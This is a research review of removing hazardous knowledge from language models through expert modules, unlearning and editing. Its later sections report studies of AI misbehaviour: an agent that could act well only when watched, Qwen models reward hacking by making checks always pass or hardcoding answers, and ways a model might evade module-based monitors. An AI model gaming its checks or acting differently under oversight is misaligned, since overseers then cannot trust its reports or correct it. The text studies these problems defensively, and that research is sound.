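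Another approach is to make the experts so small that each can specialize in a single concept. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024) built models with 262,144 experts per layer. To save memory, the model assembles each expert from two parts, each taken from a set of 512, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. One expert responds to US states, another to "Bay" in place names, and a third to "Bay" at the start of "Bayesian".

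Park and colleagues introduced subject labels only after training. They ran MMLU questions from 14 subjects through a model with 1.4 billion parameters and assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. Only about 32% of the experts met this threshold. None of the experts in OLMoE, which has 64 per layer, met it.

The researchers then deleted one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on all 14 subjects. Accuracy on the subject whose experts were deleted fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Every subject except the catch-all category "Other" lost the most accuracy when its own experts were deleted. Deleting the biology experts lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in biology and 1.9 in health, and by no more than 0.8 in any other subject. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered it by 5.5 points in chemistry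 and 2.4 in biology. The side effects were largest in neighbouring subjects, as one would expect if knowledge is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

However, Monet models of this size answered only about 34% or 35% of MMLU questions correctly, depending on the design, and guessing would give 25%, so scores had little room to fall. A drop of a few points shows that the deletion was selective, but not that it removed all of the model's knowledge of the subject.

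Programming languages gave clearer results. Deleting the Python experts from a model trained on code lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, compared with an average drop of 1.1 points for the other five languages. When asked to complete a Python function, the model without those experts sometimes continued in something like C. But programming languages have distinctive keywords and punctuation, so they are probably easier to separate than academic subjects.

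Because the sorting happens after training, a developer can also use categories that no subject tree contains. Park and colleagues looked for experts whose activity rose with the toxicity of the text. Given a toxic prompt, the original model had a 93% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered that chance to 77% with no loss in general ability, and removing 14.4% lowered it to 56% but slightly reduced general ability.

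These deletions may be easy to reverse. Deleting one of Monet's experts switches off one combination of parts, but each part remains in the model because it also belongs to 511 other experts. Park and colleagues did not compare their models with ones that had never trained on the subject.

### Sufficient experts and exclusive experts

EMO's main result concerns whether a group of experts is *sufficient* for a subject, meaning that the model can still handle the subject with only that group. The removal test concerns whether the group is *exclusive*, meaning that the model can no longer handle the subject without it. If experts A and B both store the same facts about viral replication, A is sufficient for those facts but not exclusive, because the model still has B's copy when A is deleted.

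EMO kept 32 experts per layer, deleted the other 96 and found that the model could still answer questions on the subject. It did not test whether the subject can be removed, which would mean deleting the 32 and checking whether the model could still answer them with the other 96. For future work, it suggests switching off groups of experts for gambling, adult content or risky biomedical knowledge.

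EMO's design gives reasons to expect the other experts to contain quite a lot of knowledge. The training program draws each document's pool size at random from 8 to 127, so the average pool has about 67 experts. A virology paper with an average-sized pool can therefore train more than half of the experts available to the router. Every document also trains the shared expert and the attention layers.

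The sufficient groups must also overlap. Separate groups of 32 experts for 16 MMLU subjects would require 512 experts per layer, but each layer has only 128, so an expert serves four subjects on average. Deleting one subject's group would probably also harm performance on several other subjects.

Ordinary models provide direct evidence that an expert can be active without being necessary. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily weighted of OLMoE's eight active experts, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers it tested, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, so most of what those experts did was evidently redundant. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats.

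Even experts that seem to serve only one kind of input may be dispensable. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) studied models that read both images and text. In Gemma-4, removing 123 experts that the paper classed as exclusive to images lowered the average score on five tests by 1.0 point, the same as removing 123 random experts. Removing heavily used image experts that also served text lowered it by 13.5 points. A model can therefore depend most on shared experts, which a developer could not delete without harming something else.

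A model can also retain a fact after losing the experts that seem to hold it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) identified the experts responsible for answers in GLM-4.5-Air by comparing languages in which the model answered a question correctly with languages in which it answered incorrectly. Switching those experts off left the model unable to answer in any language for only 69 of 381 questions (18%).

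The same problem exists at the level of neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that, depending on the model, only 28–40% of the top neurons for one group of text were exclusive to that group. The rest were also top neurons for at least one of the other eight groups. A developer who deleted only the exclusive neurons would leave most of the group's top neurons in place.

### Whose categories should the model follow?

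*EMO* argues against predefined domains because the labels can be ambiguous, expensive and biased, and because a fixed list has no place for new domains. The disagreements between human indexers support the point about ambiguity.

The researchers also say that predefined domains, as in FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX, limit a model's overall performance, but they compared EMO with standard MoE and dense models, not with a model trained on domain labels. The closest evidence slightly favors predefined domains. When Li and colleagues treated each document as its own domain, training loss was a little worse than with 49 topic labels.

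Document boundaries also reflect human judgment. An author decided that the vaccine paper should contain virology, engineering and statistics, and EMO trains a single pool on all of it. If the pool learns statistics from the paper, removing that pool could remove some statistics too. Someone also has to decide what counts as virology and supply example questions before EMO can find the experts for it, though this is much less work than labelling a corpus.

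Choosing experts after training helps when categories change. If a regulator redefines a subject, the developer can select experts again with new examples, whereas GRAM would need new training. So far, though, EMO's results support this method only for choosing which experts to keep.

The main difficulty for removal is that nothing in this kind of training makes the groups match the one a regulator wants to remove. EMO's training rewards predicting text well, and one resulting cluster combined health, medicine and wellness. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would want to remove a small part of virology and keep the advice on diet and sleep. In GRAM, by contrast, Roland and colleagues chose the category in advance, so they could give virology its own module even though it was a tiny part of the training text.

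## Removing a subject from a trained model, and inferring it from what remains

GRAM needs its modules in place before training starts. Most existing models have no such modules, and ordinary training has already spread their knowledge of hazardous subjects across their parameters. Removing a subject from one of these models tests the subject's boundary, because other knowledge may disappear with it and the knowledge that stays may still imply what the developer removed.

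### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

In October 2026, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented REX, a way to add removable experts to a finished MoE model, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They first count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every MoE layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts and turn down the originals. They then train the model on both kinds of text. General text runs through and updates only the original experts. Hazardous text can update only the copies, and in four of the six cases tested, the researchers froze the copies too, so hazardous text trained only the router. Two added penalties push the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and other tokens elsewhere.

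After this training, the researchers delete the copies. They then give the remaining experts a light round of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of a subject. A developer can save the deleted copies and restore them for vetted users.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The score is only a proxy, since being able to answer such questions is far from being able to make a weapon. The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, the broad test of academic subjects. Both tests offer four answers per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

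Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 80.8% on the biology part of WMDP with its new experts in place and 32.4% without them, a drop of 48.4 points. Removing the experts lowered its MMLU score by only 2.9 points. Both drops compare two versions of the treated model. The original model scored 82.4% on MMLU, 5.2 points higher than the 77.2% the treated model scored without the experts.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

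An average can hide damage to a few subjects, so the researchers separately scored the MMLU subjects nearest to the removed one. These were ten biology and health subjects (15% of the questions) for biosecurity and four computer science subjects (3%) for cybersecurity. The scores below are percentages for the original model and for the model after deletion and RMU.

| Model and removed subject | WMDP | Neighbouring MMLU subjects | Other MMLU subjects |
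|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 83.2 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 83.4 → 29.6 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.9 → 33.6 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 → 28.2 | 81.8 → 58.5 | 82.5 → 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 → 26.3 | 87.4 → 72.1 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 → 29.4 | 69.7 → 47.3 | 74.5 → 72.7 |

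The biology and health subjects account for 57% to 75% of the loss on MMLU. Qwen3.5's scores in these subjects fell by 20 points, about a third of its margin over guessing. Because the subjects make up 15% of the MMLU average, this contributed 3 points to the total drop of 5.2. The contrast between the related subjects and the overall average is sharper for cybersecurity, where Intern-S2's computer science scores fell by 15.3 points but its MMLU average fell by only 0.9.

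Some of the loss in biology is intended, because MMLU includes virology questions. But these make up less than a tenth of the questions in the ten subjects, so getting all of them wrong would lower a model's score by less than 10 points.

The method may cause part of the damage. REX turns down the original experts that the model uses most for hazardous biology, and the model presumably uses many of the same ones for ordinary biology. The researchers had no model trained without the hazardous text, so they could not measure how much of the loss was unavoidable.

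RMU, a gentler treatment, gave a low WMDP score with less damage, but the effect did not last. Applying it to the original Intern-S2, without moving or deleting anything, lowered the biology score to 33.3%, while neighbouring subjects stayed at 85.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning then brought the biology score back to 81.0%, so RMU had apparently blocked the answers and left the knowledge in place. The damage to neighbouring subjects may therefore be a sign that REX actually removed knowledge.

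Deletion also hurt one ability outside the neighbouring group. In Gemma 4, deleting the cybersecurity experts lowered the scores on cybersecurity and school mathematics by 9.5 points each. After further fine-tuning, the same deletion lowered the mathematics score by only 2.2 points, so the first result may reflect a fragile model more than knowledge shared between the two subjects.

### What the new experts did not hold

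The 48.4-point drop depends on RMU as well as on deletion. These are the WMDP biology scores at each stage, in percent:

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| After REX training, new experts in place | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Deletion, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Deletion, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
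| Deletion, RMU, then fine-tuning with the new experts back in place, then deletion again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept 39.3 of its 54.4 points above chance, or 72%. Deleting the same number of original experts at random left an average score of 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the model's knowledge of the subject, but it could still answer most of the questions without them.

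The researchers think the remaining knowledge is partly in the original experts, where training did not fully erase it, and partly in components that REX never retrains, such as the attention layers. The experiment does not show how much is in each. The masking rule from SGTM keeps new biology out of the original experts but does not remove the biology already there. With that rule alone, Intern-S2 was at 68.4% after deletion.

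The new experts were nearly sufficient for the subject, but much of their knowledge was also in the rest of the model. In Qwen3.5, deleting them lowered the score by 18.9 points before RMU and 48.4 points after it. The drop was smaller before RMU because the model could still answer many of the questions without them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the cleaned models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science parts removed. Scores in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 rose almost exactly to their level before RMU, so fine-tuning reversed the effect of RMU but not that of deletion. The fine-tuning text could have taught the models little of this biology, so the knowledge had most likely remained in parameters that also serve other subjects.

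Putting the new experts back during fine-tuning and deleting them afterwards reduced the rebound, although Intern-S2 still ended at 55.0%. The researchers' explanation, which resembles absorption, is that the router sends related text to the new experts, so whatever they learn from it is deleted with them. Someone who fine-tunes the public version would not have those experts, so the higher scores from fine-tuning without them are the better guide to what could happen after release.

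REX still did better than nine older unlearning methods put through the same fine-tuning. On biology, its final scores were 19.5 to 33.2 points lower than those of the best usable alternative. Its removal of cybersecurity knowledge lasted better than its removal of biology, with final scores between 27.3% and 34.0%.

### Facts that share a passage

Part of the difficulty may come from how the training text combines facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people, then tried to make the models forget some of those facts. They wrote the texts themselves, so they could control which facts appeared together. Unlearning was much harder when a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. It was easier when everything in a passage was to be forgotten, or when each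 fact at least had its own sentence. Facts stated in several different ways were also harder to remove.

The paper on vaccine manufacture is a difficult case because it mixes subjects within paragraphs and because other papers restate its methods. However, these experiments involved short biographical facts learned in fine-tuning. A science that a model learns over its whole training could behave differently.

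The order of earlier training can also affect whether unlearning removes a fact or only one phrasing of it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model in six different sequences, then used the same method to make each copy unlearn a particular phrasing of an unwanted answer. Equivalent phrasings survived after four of the sequences and faded after the other two.

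### Facts that follow from other facts

A multiple-choice score does not show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. Some of the questions that Intern-S2 still answered after deletion may require only general biology. If so, a more thorough search for stored virology would not have stopped the model from answering them.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses family relationships to study this problem. Suppose a model has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone who gets those two facts from the model can deduce the forgotten one. The paper calls unlearning deep only if the target fact can't be deduced from what the model retains.

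To block every deduction, the model usually has to forget other facts along with the target. A minimal set is a group of facts that is just large enough to do this. If *U* is everything the model forgot and *M* is the minimal set that *U* covers best, then

recall = share of *M* that is in *U*

accuracy = share of the facts outside *M* that the model still knows

Perfect deep unlearning scores 1 on both measures. Recall is easy to misread. Every fact in a minimal set has to be removed, so any recall below 1 means the target still follows from the remaining facts.

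The researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of deduction. They taught the facts to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. They measured recall, which is how thoroughly a model forgot the target, and accuracy, which is the share of facts it kept among those it should have kept. No method reached 0.8 on both in any model. When recall was at least 0.8, the best accuracy was 0.77, so even the best result lost nearly a quarter of the facts that should have been kept. Models could forget the target fact alone with little loss of other facts.

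The damage was again concentrated in facts close to those removed. In the two larger models, the best-performing method kept more than 80% of birth years, birthplaces and jobs, but only about 60% of family relationships.

There was also no single correct set of facts to remove. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. A developer who wants to conceal who Camila's child is could remove either the fact of her marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is. Neither option is logically better, so what to remove to hide even a single fact is partly the developer's choice.

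Later work moved beyond invented families. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) used connected facts that models had learned from real text and found that standard evaluations often overestimate how well unlearning works. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a benchmark with six types of logical inference.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to limit how much else a model has to forget so that it can't infer a removed fact. They used relationships from the Harry Potter novels that Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B already knew. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can infer it from their having the same father, or from their having the same mother. Each of these paths consists of two facts, one about Ron and one about Ginny. Removing one fact from each path breaks both, so the model doesn't have to forget all four. The researchers'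 method searches the model for such paths and gives each fact a weight, which is higher for facts the model holds more confidently. It then removes the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks all the paths it has found.

They tested this on 100 target facts with five unlearning methods. The figures below are for a method that also trains the model on material it should keep. The forgetting score is 0 if the supporting paths are as strong as before and 1 if every path is broken. The other score is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

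| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5: forgetting | Qwen3.5: nearby facts | Gemma 4: forgetting | Gemma 4: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut worked well in Qwen3.5. In Gemma 4 it preserved most of the nearby facts but left many of the paths usable. With two of the other methods, removing all supporting facts from Gemma 4 changed all its answers about nearby facts and reduced its score on a reasoning test to zero, but its MMLU score fell only from 76% to about 73%. These badly damaged models received a perfect forgetting score of 1, because any wrong answer counts as a broken path.

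Forgetting also became less thorough as the number of targets grew. In Qwen3.5, the average score with the minimum cut fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the paths for the additional facts. A subject such as virology has far more than 200 facts, and nobody has a complete list of which facts follow from which others.

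### Edits that do not spread

If a model derived one fact from another, changing the source fact would also change the derived one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested this by editing facts instead of removing them. For example, if a developer changes the team that Lionel Messi plays for, the model's answers about his league and country of residence should also change, but its answers about unrelated facts should not.

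A benchmark for editing facts in language models has 4,000 edits and checks six kinds of effect, including logical consequences, combinations with other facts, and whether unrelated facts survive. The results include only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand, yet the average accuracy of three editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits carried over well to other names for the same person but often did not carry over to the logical consequences of the new fact. One method, applied to GPT-J, got 54% of those consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more connections to other facts.

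Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the parameters, by 29 points on average in LLaMA. The model could evidently infer many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, which suggests that it had stored many of the related facts separately instead of deriving them from the one the researchers edited. Separate storage makes it easier for a developer to remove one fact and keep related ones, but harder to remove everything the fact implies.

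*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared editing and unlearning in 13 newer models. It arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in trees, with broad concepts at the top and details at the bottom. Editing tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning tended to leave unchanged related facts that should have changed. Facts about history were the hardest to change, which might mean that some subjects are harder to remove than others. This is weak evidence, since accuracy across the four subjects was between about 22% and 32% on questions with four possible answers, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's version of unlearning also replaced old facts with new ones, so it was not pure removal.

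Side effects need not follow the divisions of a subject taxonomy. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them mainly to correlations in a model's internal representations, which differ from the way people organize knowledge. In the REX experiments, however, much of the damage fell on subjects that a librarian would also consider closely related. A taxonomy may therefore be a reasonable guide to where to look for damage, even if it cannot prevent the damage.

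### Inferring what no document states

In the family experiments, the model had learned the premises as explicit facts. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer something that no single training document contained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements relating the locations of five hidden cities to those of known ones. A typical statement gave the distance from "City 50337" to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. When later asked what City 50337 was, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. The prompt contained none of the statements, and the models did not reason in writing before answering.

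Four other tasks involved coins, arithmetic functions, mixtures of two functions, and hidden true-or-false values. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In 22 of 24 cases, the trained models' probabilities were enough to identify which coin they had seen. The models did poorly on the mixtures, though better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

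The hidden city was fairly easy to infer, because the models already knew about Paris and only had to work out that a new name referred to it. Reconstructing a laboratory method that the training text never describes would be much harder. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage such inferences with dangerous knowledge, but that judgement does not carry over to today's far more capable models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain patterns in later training data.

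### Models that re-derive missing knowledge

A fact is stored if the model can produce it directly, and inferable if the model can derive it from other stored facts. Deleting a module can remove a stored fact, but the fact remains inferable if its premises are in other modules, however well training confined the subject to the deleted one.

The removal test permits a model to infer parts of the removed subject from what remains, since a model that never read the subject's documents could do the same. To prevent these inferences, a developer would also have to remove their premises, many of which probably belong to neighbouring subjects. If removing a virology module had to block every such inference, the module might have to include a good deal of cell biology, which is also needed for medicine.

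One question in the online discussion of GRAM is whether the method will remain useful once models can learn continually and re-derive whatever is missing. The reply, published with the post by Roland and colleagues, is that data filtering has the same problem but both methods are still worthwhile. If a user feeds a model large amounts of virology, the company that runs the model can monitor the text and intervene. Working through millions of tokens of virology also takes more computation than using knowledge the model already has.

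The first argument applies only while a company controls access to the model. It also doesn't cover inferences from what the model already knows, because the user's prompt may contain nothing suspicious. The argument about the effort of deriving missing knowledge is more general, but its strength depends on the length of the derivation. Inferring a family relationship takes two facts, but a laboratory method may depend on experimental results, such as which conditions a virus tolerates. A model cannot deduce those results from general biology if they are missing from the remaining training text.

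## Tests of subject modules for oversight and interpretability

Researchers have used real subjects to test removing knowledge from a model, but not to test oversight or interpretability. The main oversight experiments divide a model's behaviour instead of its knowledge, and most of the evidence on interpretability comes from experiments with handwritten digits and the word "California".

### Diamonds and ghosts

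Cloud and colleagues tested oversight with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps. The researchers want the agent to reach the diamond. At the start of each episode, the training program puts each object under oversight with a fixed probability, called the oversight level. If the agent ends at an object without oversight, the program records only that the agent reached an object, not which one.

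The agent can see which objects are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when watched. No reward function can prevent this, because the reward would have to depend on behavior that cannot be observed.

The agent's network has two experts and a gate that sets how much each contributes. The agent earns the same reward for reaching the diamond or the ghost. When the training program can identify which one the agent reached, it updates only the matching expert and trains the gate to favour that expert. In the remaining episodes, it updates the whole network. After training, the researchers fix the gate so that only the diamond expert acts.

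| Method | Use of episodes with unknown outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Updates the whole network | Heads for the diamond even when unwatched |
| Penalty for observed ghosts | Rewards them as successes | Goes to the ghost when it is nearer and unwatched |
| Filtering | Discards them | Fails to learn the best route to the diamond below 40% oversight |

Gradient routing had some success with only 1% oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the other two methods with six times as much oversight. The researchers also trained an agent on correspondingly fewer episodes, but with full knowledge of every outcome. At 10% oversight, this agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, though it eventually did better. The diamond expert had not learned to avoid ghosts, so it walked into any ghost on its shortest path to the diamond.

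The experiment separates two behaviours that need nearly the same skills, since both experts have to locate an object and find a path to it. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its dispositions, which determine how it uses those capabilities. They expect the disposition to hack to be easier to isolate than the skills, because a security researcher and a criminal hacker share many skills. The result shows that a few labels can be enough to separate two behaviours, but it is weak evidence that virology can be separated from immunology.

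### Cheating in language models

*Selective modularity* proposed using the same approach against reward hacking, in which a language model cheats on its training tasks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tested this in October 2026 with a method called GRAFT, which adds two sets of neurons, called adapters, to a finished model. Both adapters learn from most attempts at a task, but when an imperfect monitor flags an attempt as cheating, only the "forget" adapter learns from it. The developer deletes that adapter after training. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

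In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target value, and return both its solution and the code that checks it. It could cheat by making the check always pass, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model gave up that trick but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. The GRAFT model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the forget adapter. Afterwards it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the model before this training. Its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher when tested on a version where cheating was impossible.

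A larger test used Qwen3-32B, trained on records of programming work, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the finished model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained with all the cheating filtered out cheated on about 30%. However, each method had only one training run. Without the prompt to cheat, a version trained without routing also cheated rarely, and it solved more tasks.

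GRAFT's success may not carry over to subjects. In the arithmetic test, the model may never have learned the undetectable tricks because the detectable one already earned full reward. A training corpus, by contrast, contains whatever virology the labels missed, regardless of what the model does.

### Module activity as an alarm

A subject module could also serve as a sensor, as in Wybitul's scheme for checking a user's clearance when the virology module activates. Watts and Sokol (2026) extend this idea in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*. AI companies now monitor their models largely by reading the models' written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Watts and Sokol therefore want a signal that a model cannot suppress without losing the ability it is using.

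In their design, a shared part of the model processes each token, then a router sends it to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology or cyberattacks. More shared layers then produce the output. A monitor records which modules the tokens are sent to and looks especially for hazardous subjects combined with deception or long-term planning. The company could respond by switching off a module, requiring permission for certain actions or handing the task to a weaker model.

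An alarm attached to a subject module works only if the module is active whenever the model uses the subject and inactive otherwise. The first condition can fail if knowledge of the subject leaks into the rest of the model. After the REX researchers deleted the experts in Intern-S2 that were meant to hold hazardous biology, the model kept 72% of its above-chance score. An alarm attached to those experts might therefore not go off when the rest of the model can answer a question about hazardous biology without them.

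Watts and Sokol reply that a model may still rely on the module even if some of the knowledge is stored elsewhere, because it learned to during training and the module improves its answers. If so, partial localization could be enough to flag most ordinary use. It would be much less useful against someone who deliberately keeps the module from activating.

Later training could also move the ability out of the module. Watts and Sokol warn developers never to penalize a model for setting off the monitor, since that could teach it to avoid the module. To test for this directly, they propose penalizing use of the module during fine-tuning and checking whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere. They list five experiments, including one that measures false alarms, but have not run any of them. They also acknowledge that a model might combine harmless abilities, such as general chemistry and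 planning, into a dangerous one, though they expect using the specialist module to be easier.

The second condition rules out a simple alarm based on GRAM. Roland and colleagues gave GRAM no learned router, so a module that is switched on processes every token, even in a recipe. A monitor would have to measure the strength of the module's output, or run the model with and without the module and compare the predictions.

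GRAM also trains its modules on ordinary text. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the training program switched on one of the four modules at random for a fifth of this text, so each module processed about 0.8 billion tokens of it. The virology module processed only about 0.12 billion tokens of virology, including repeats. It may have learned little from the ordinary text, because the core could already predict much of it, but nothing in the training rewards the module for having little effect on such text.

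A gate could keep a module inactive, but *Selective modularity* points out that this conflicts with absorption, which happens only if the module is active on unlabelled text. A developer could leave the gate open for all unlabelled text, but the module would then also train on a lot of harmless material.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

Few requests concern hazardous subjects, so even modest activity in the module on ordinary text would cause many false alarms. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries are about pathogens, or 8,500 in a million. The table shows the results if the module sets off the alarm for 95% of these, at three assumed rates of false alarms on the other 991,500.

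| Assumed false-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,075 | 19,830 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 8,075 | 4,958 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 8,075 | 992 | 89% |

The middle rate is close to the share of queries that, according to Wybitul, existing safety classifiers wrongly refuse. A module would need a rate at least that low to improve on them.

Most of the correct alarms would also be for legitimate questions. If one pathogen request in a thousand came from someone planning harm, the alarm would catch about eight of these harmful requests per million requests of all kinds. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the same million requests would set off nearly 28,000 alarms, so only about one alarm in 3,500 would involve someone planning harm. An alarm like that could reasonably trigger a quick check of credentials, but not a human investigation of every case.

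A low false activation rate per token can still produce a high rate per request. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and each ordinary token has an independent 0.1% chance of activating the module strongly. The chance of at least one false activation is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the alarm requires at least five such tokens, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.02%. But false activations would probably cluster. For example, a question about yeast cultures might activate the module many times. Requiring several tokens would then help less than this calculation suggests, and could miss short answers.

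Watts and Sokol's combined signal would also reduce false alarms, but some would remain because honest virologists plan ahead too. Watts and Sokol note that a model's deception experts might activate when the model is only assessing whether something it has read online is true.

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

For interpretability, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw the images from them. They routed the gradients so that digits 0–4 shaped the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 shaped the last 16. They also added penalties, mainly to keep the numbers small. They trained a separate decoder to redraw all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone, to find out what those numbers contained. The table gives that decoder's average error per pixel.

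| How the network was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties, digits 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A penalty but no routing, digits 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the decoder drew almost the same shape for every digit from 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers held almost no information that distinguishes those digits. But the split depended on the penalties. A similar split also worked in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, but it significantly reduced the network's accuracy.

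The third row shows that an accurate label can be misleading. A developer could truthfully label that network's code "trained on 5–9", but the code was just as good for redrawing 0–4.

### One number for California

When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one dimension of a language model's internal activity, that dimension also came to represent other American states. The researchers then changed the model's value on that dimension by a fixed amount while it was writing. Four of the five published samples mentioned California, often clumsily, as in the claim that the California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida, and the fifth was about the nervous system. None of the five samples written without the change mentioned California.

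This is better evidence of function than a training label, because the researchers changed the value and observed the effect. The steered text was also full of other states, as expected from that dimension.

### A module's training data and its function

The label on a virology module shows where virology text was allowed to change the model, but not what the module computes. The module might store facts about viruses, recognize the style of biomedical papers or adjust calculations that the core has mostly done already. To find out, a researcher still has to examine the module's features, or measure the effects of changing its activity or switching it off.

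In GRAFT, a Qwen3-8B model learned to cheat on arithmetic tasks, mainly by replacing the test. On a different set of programming problems, it cheated in about 40% of attempts with its forget adapter and 10% with the adapter deleted, compared with 11.5% before this training. With the adapter, it most often wrote the expected answers directly into its code, which was impossible in the arithmetic tasks, so the adapter had evidently learned something broader than the trick the monitor flagged. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the adapter hardly increased cheating, and deleting it made the model slightly worse at the task. Someone who saw only a list of the attempts that trained the adapter would not have predicted either result.

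A label can still save researchers time. Each GRAM module in the 800-million-parameter experiment has 49 million parameters, about 6% of that figure, so a researcher interested in virology can start with a much smaller part of the model. But every module takes its input from the core and adds its output to the core's, so the researcher can't understand the module without understanding some of the core. The experiments on subject modules measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether the modules make models easier to understand.

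Many of the skills that safety researchers most want to understand apply across subjects. Reasoning and a command of style, for example, both help with virology, law and cookery. Text on every subject trains these skills in the core, and once the core has learned them, little error remains for a module to learn from. Putting them in the virology module would also make the model worse at everything else whenever that module was off.

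They are also hard to label. Stories, negotiations and scientific arguments all involve reasoning, along with much else the model should learn. *Selective modularity* adds that whether a statement is honest depends on what the model believes, so a person can't label it from the text alone. It suggests using classifiers or probes of the model's internal activity to decide how strongly to route each token, but leaves open how to make this work. Watts and Sokol hope to give deception and long-term planning their own experts, but they concede that such skills are harder to isolate fully than hazardous subjects.

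*Selective modularity* argues that even failed attempts to build such modules would be informative. If developers can't cleanly separate a skill even when they train a model for that purpose, interpretability researchers are unlikely to find it cleanly separated in an ordinary model.
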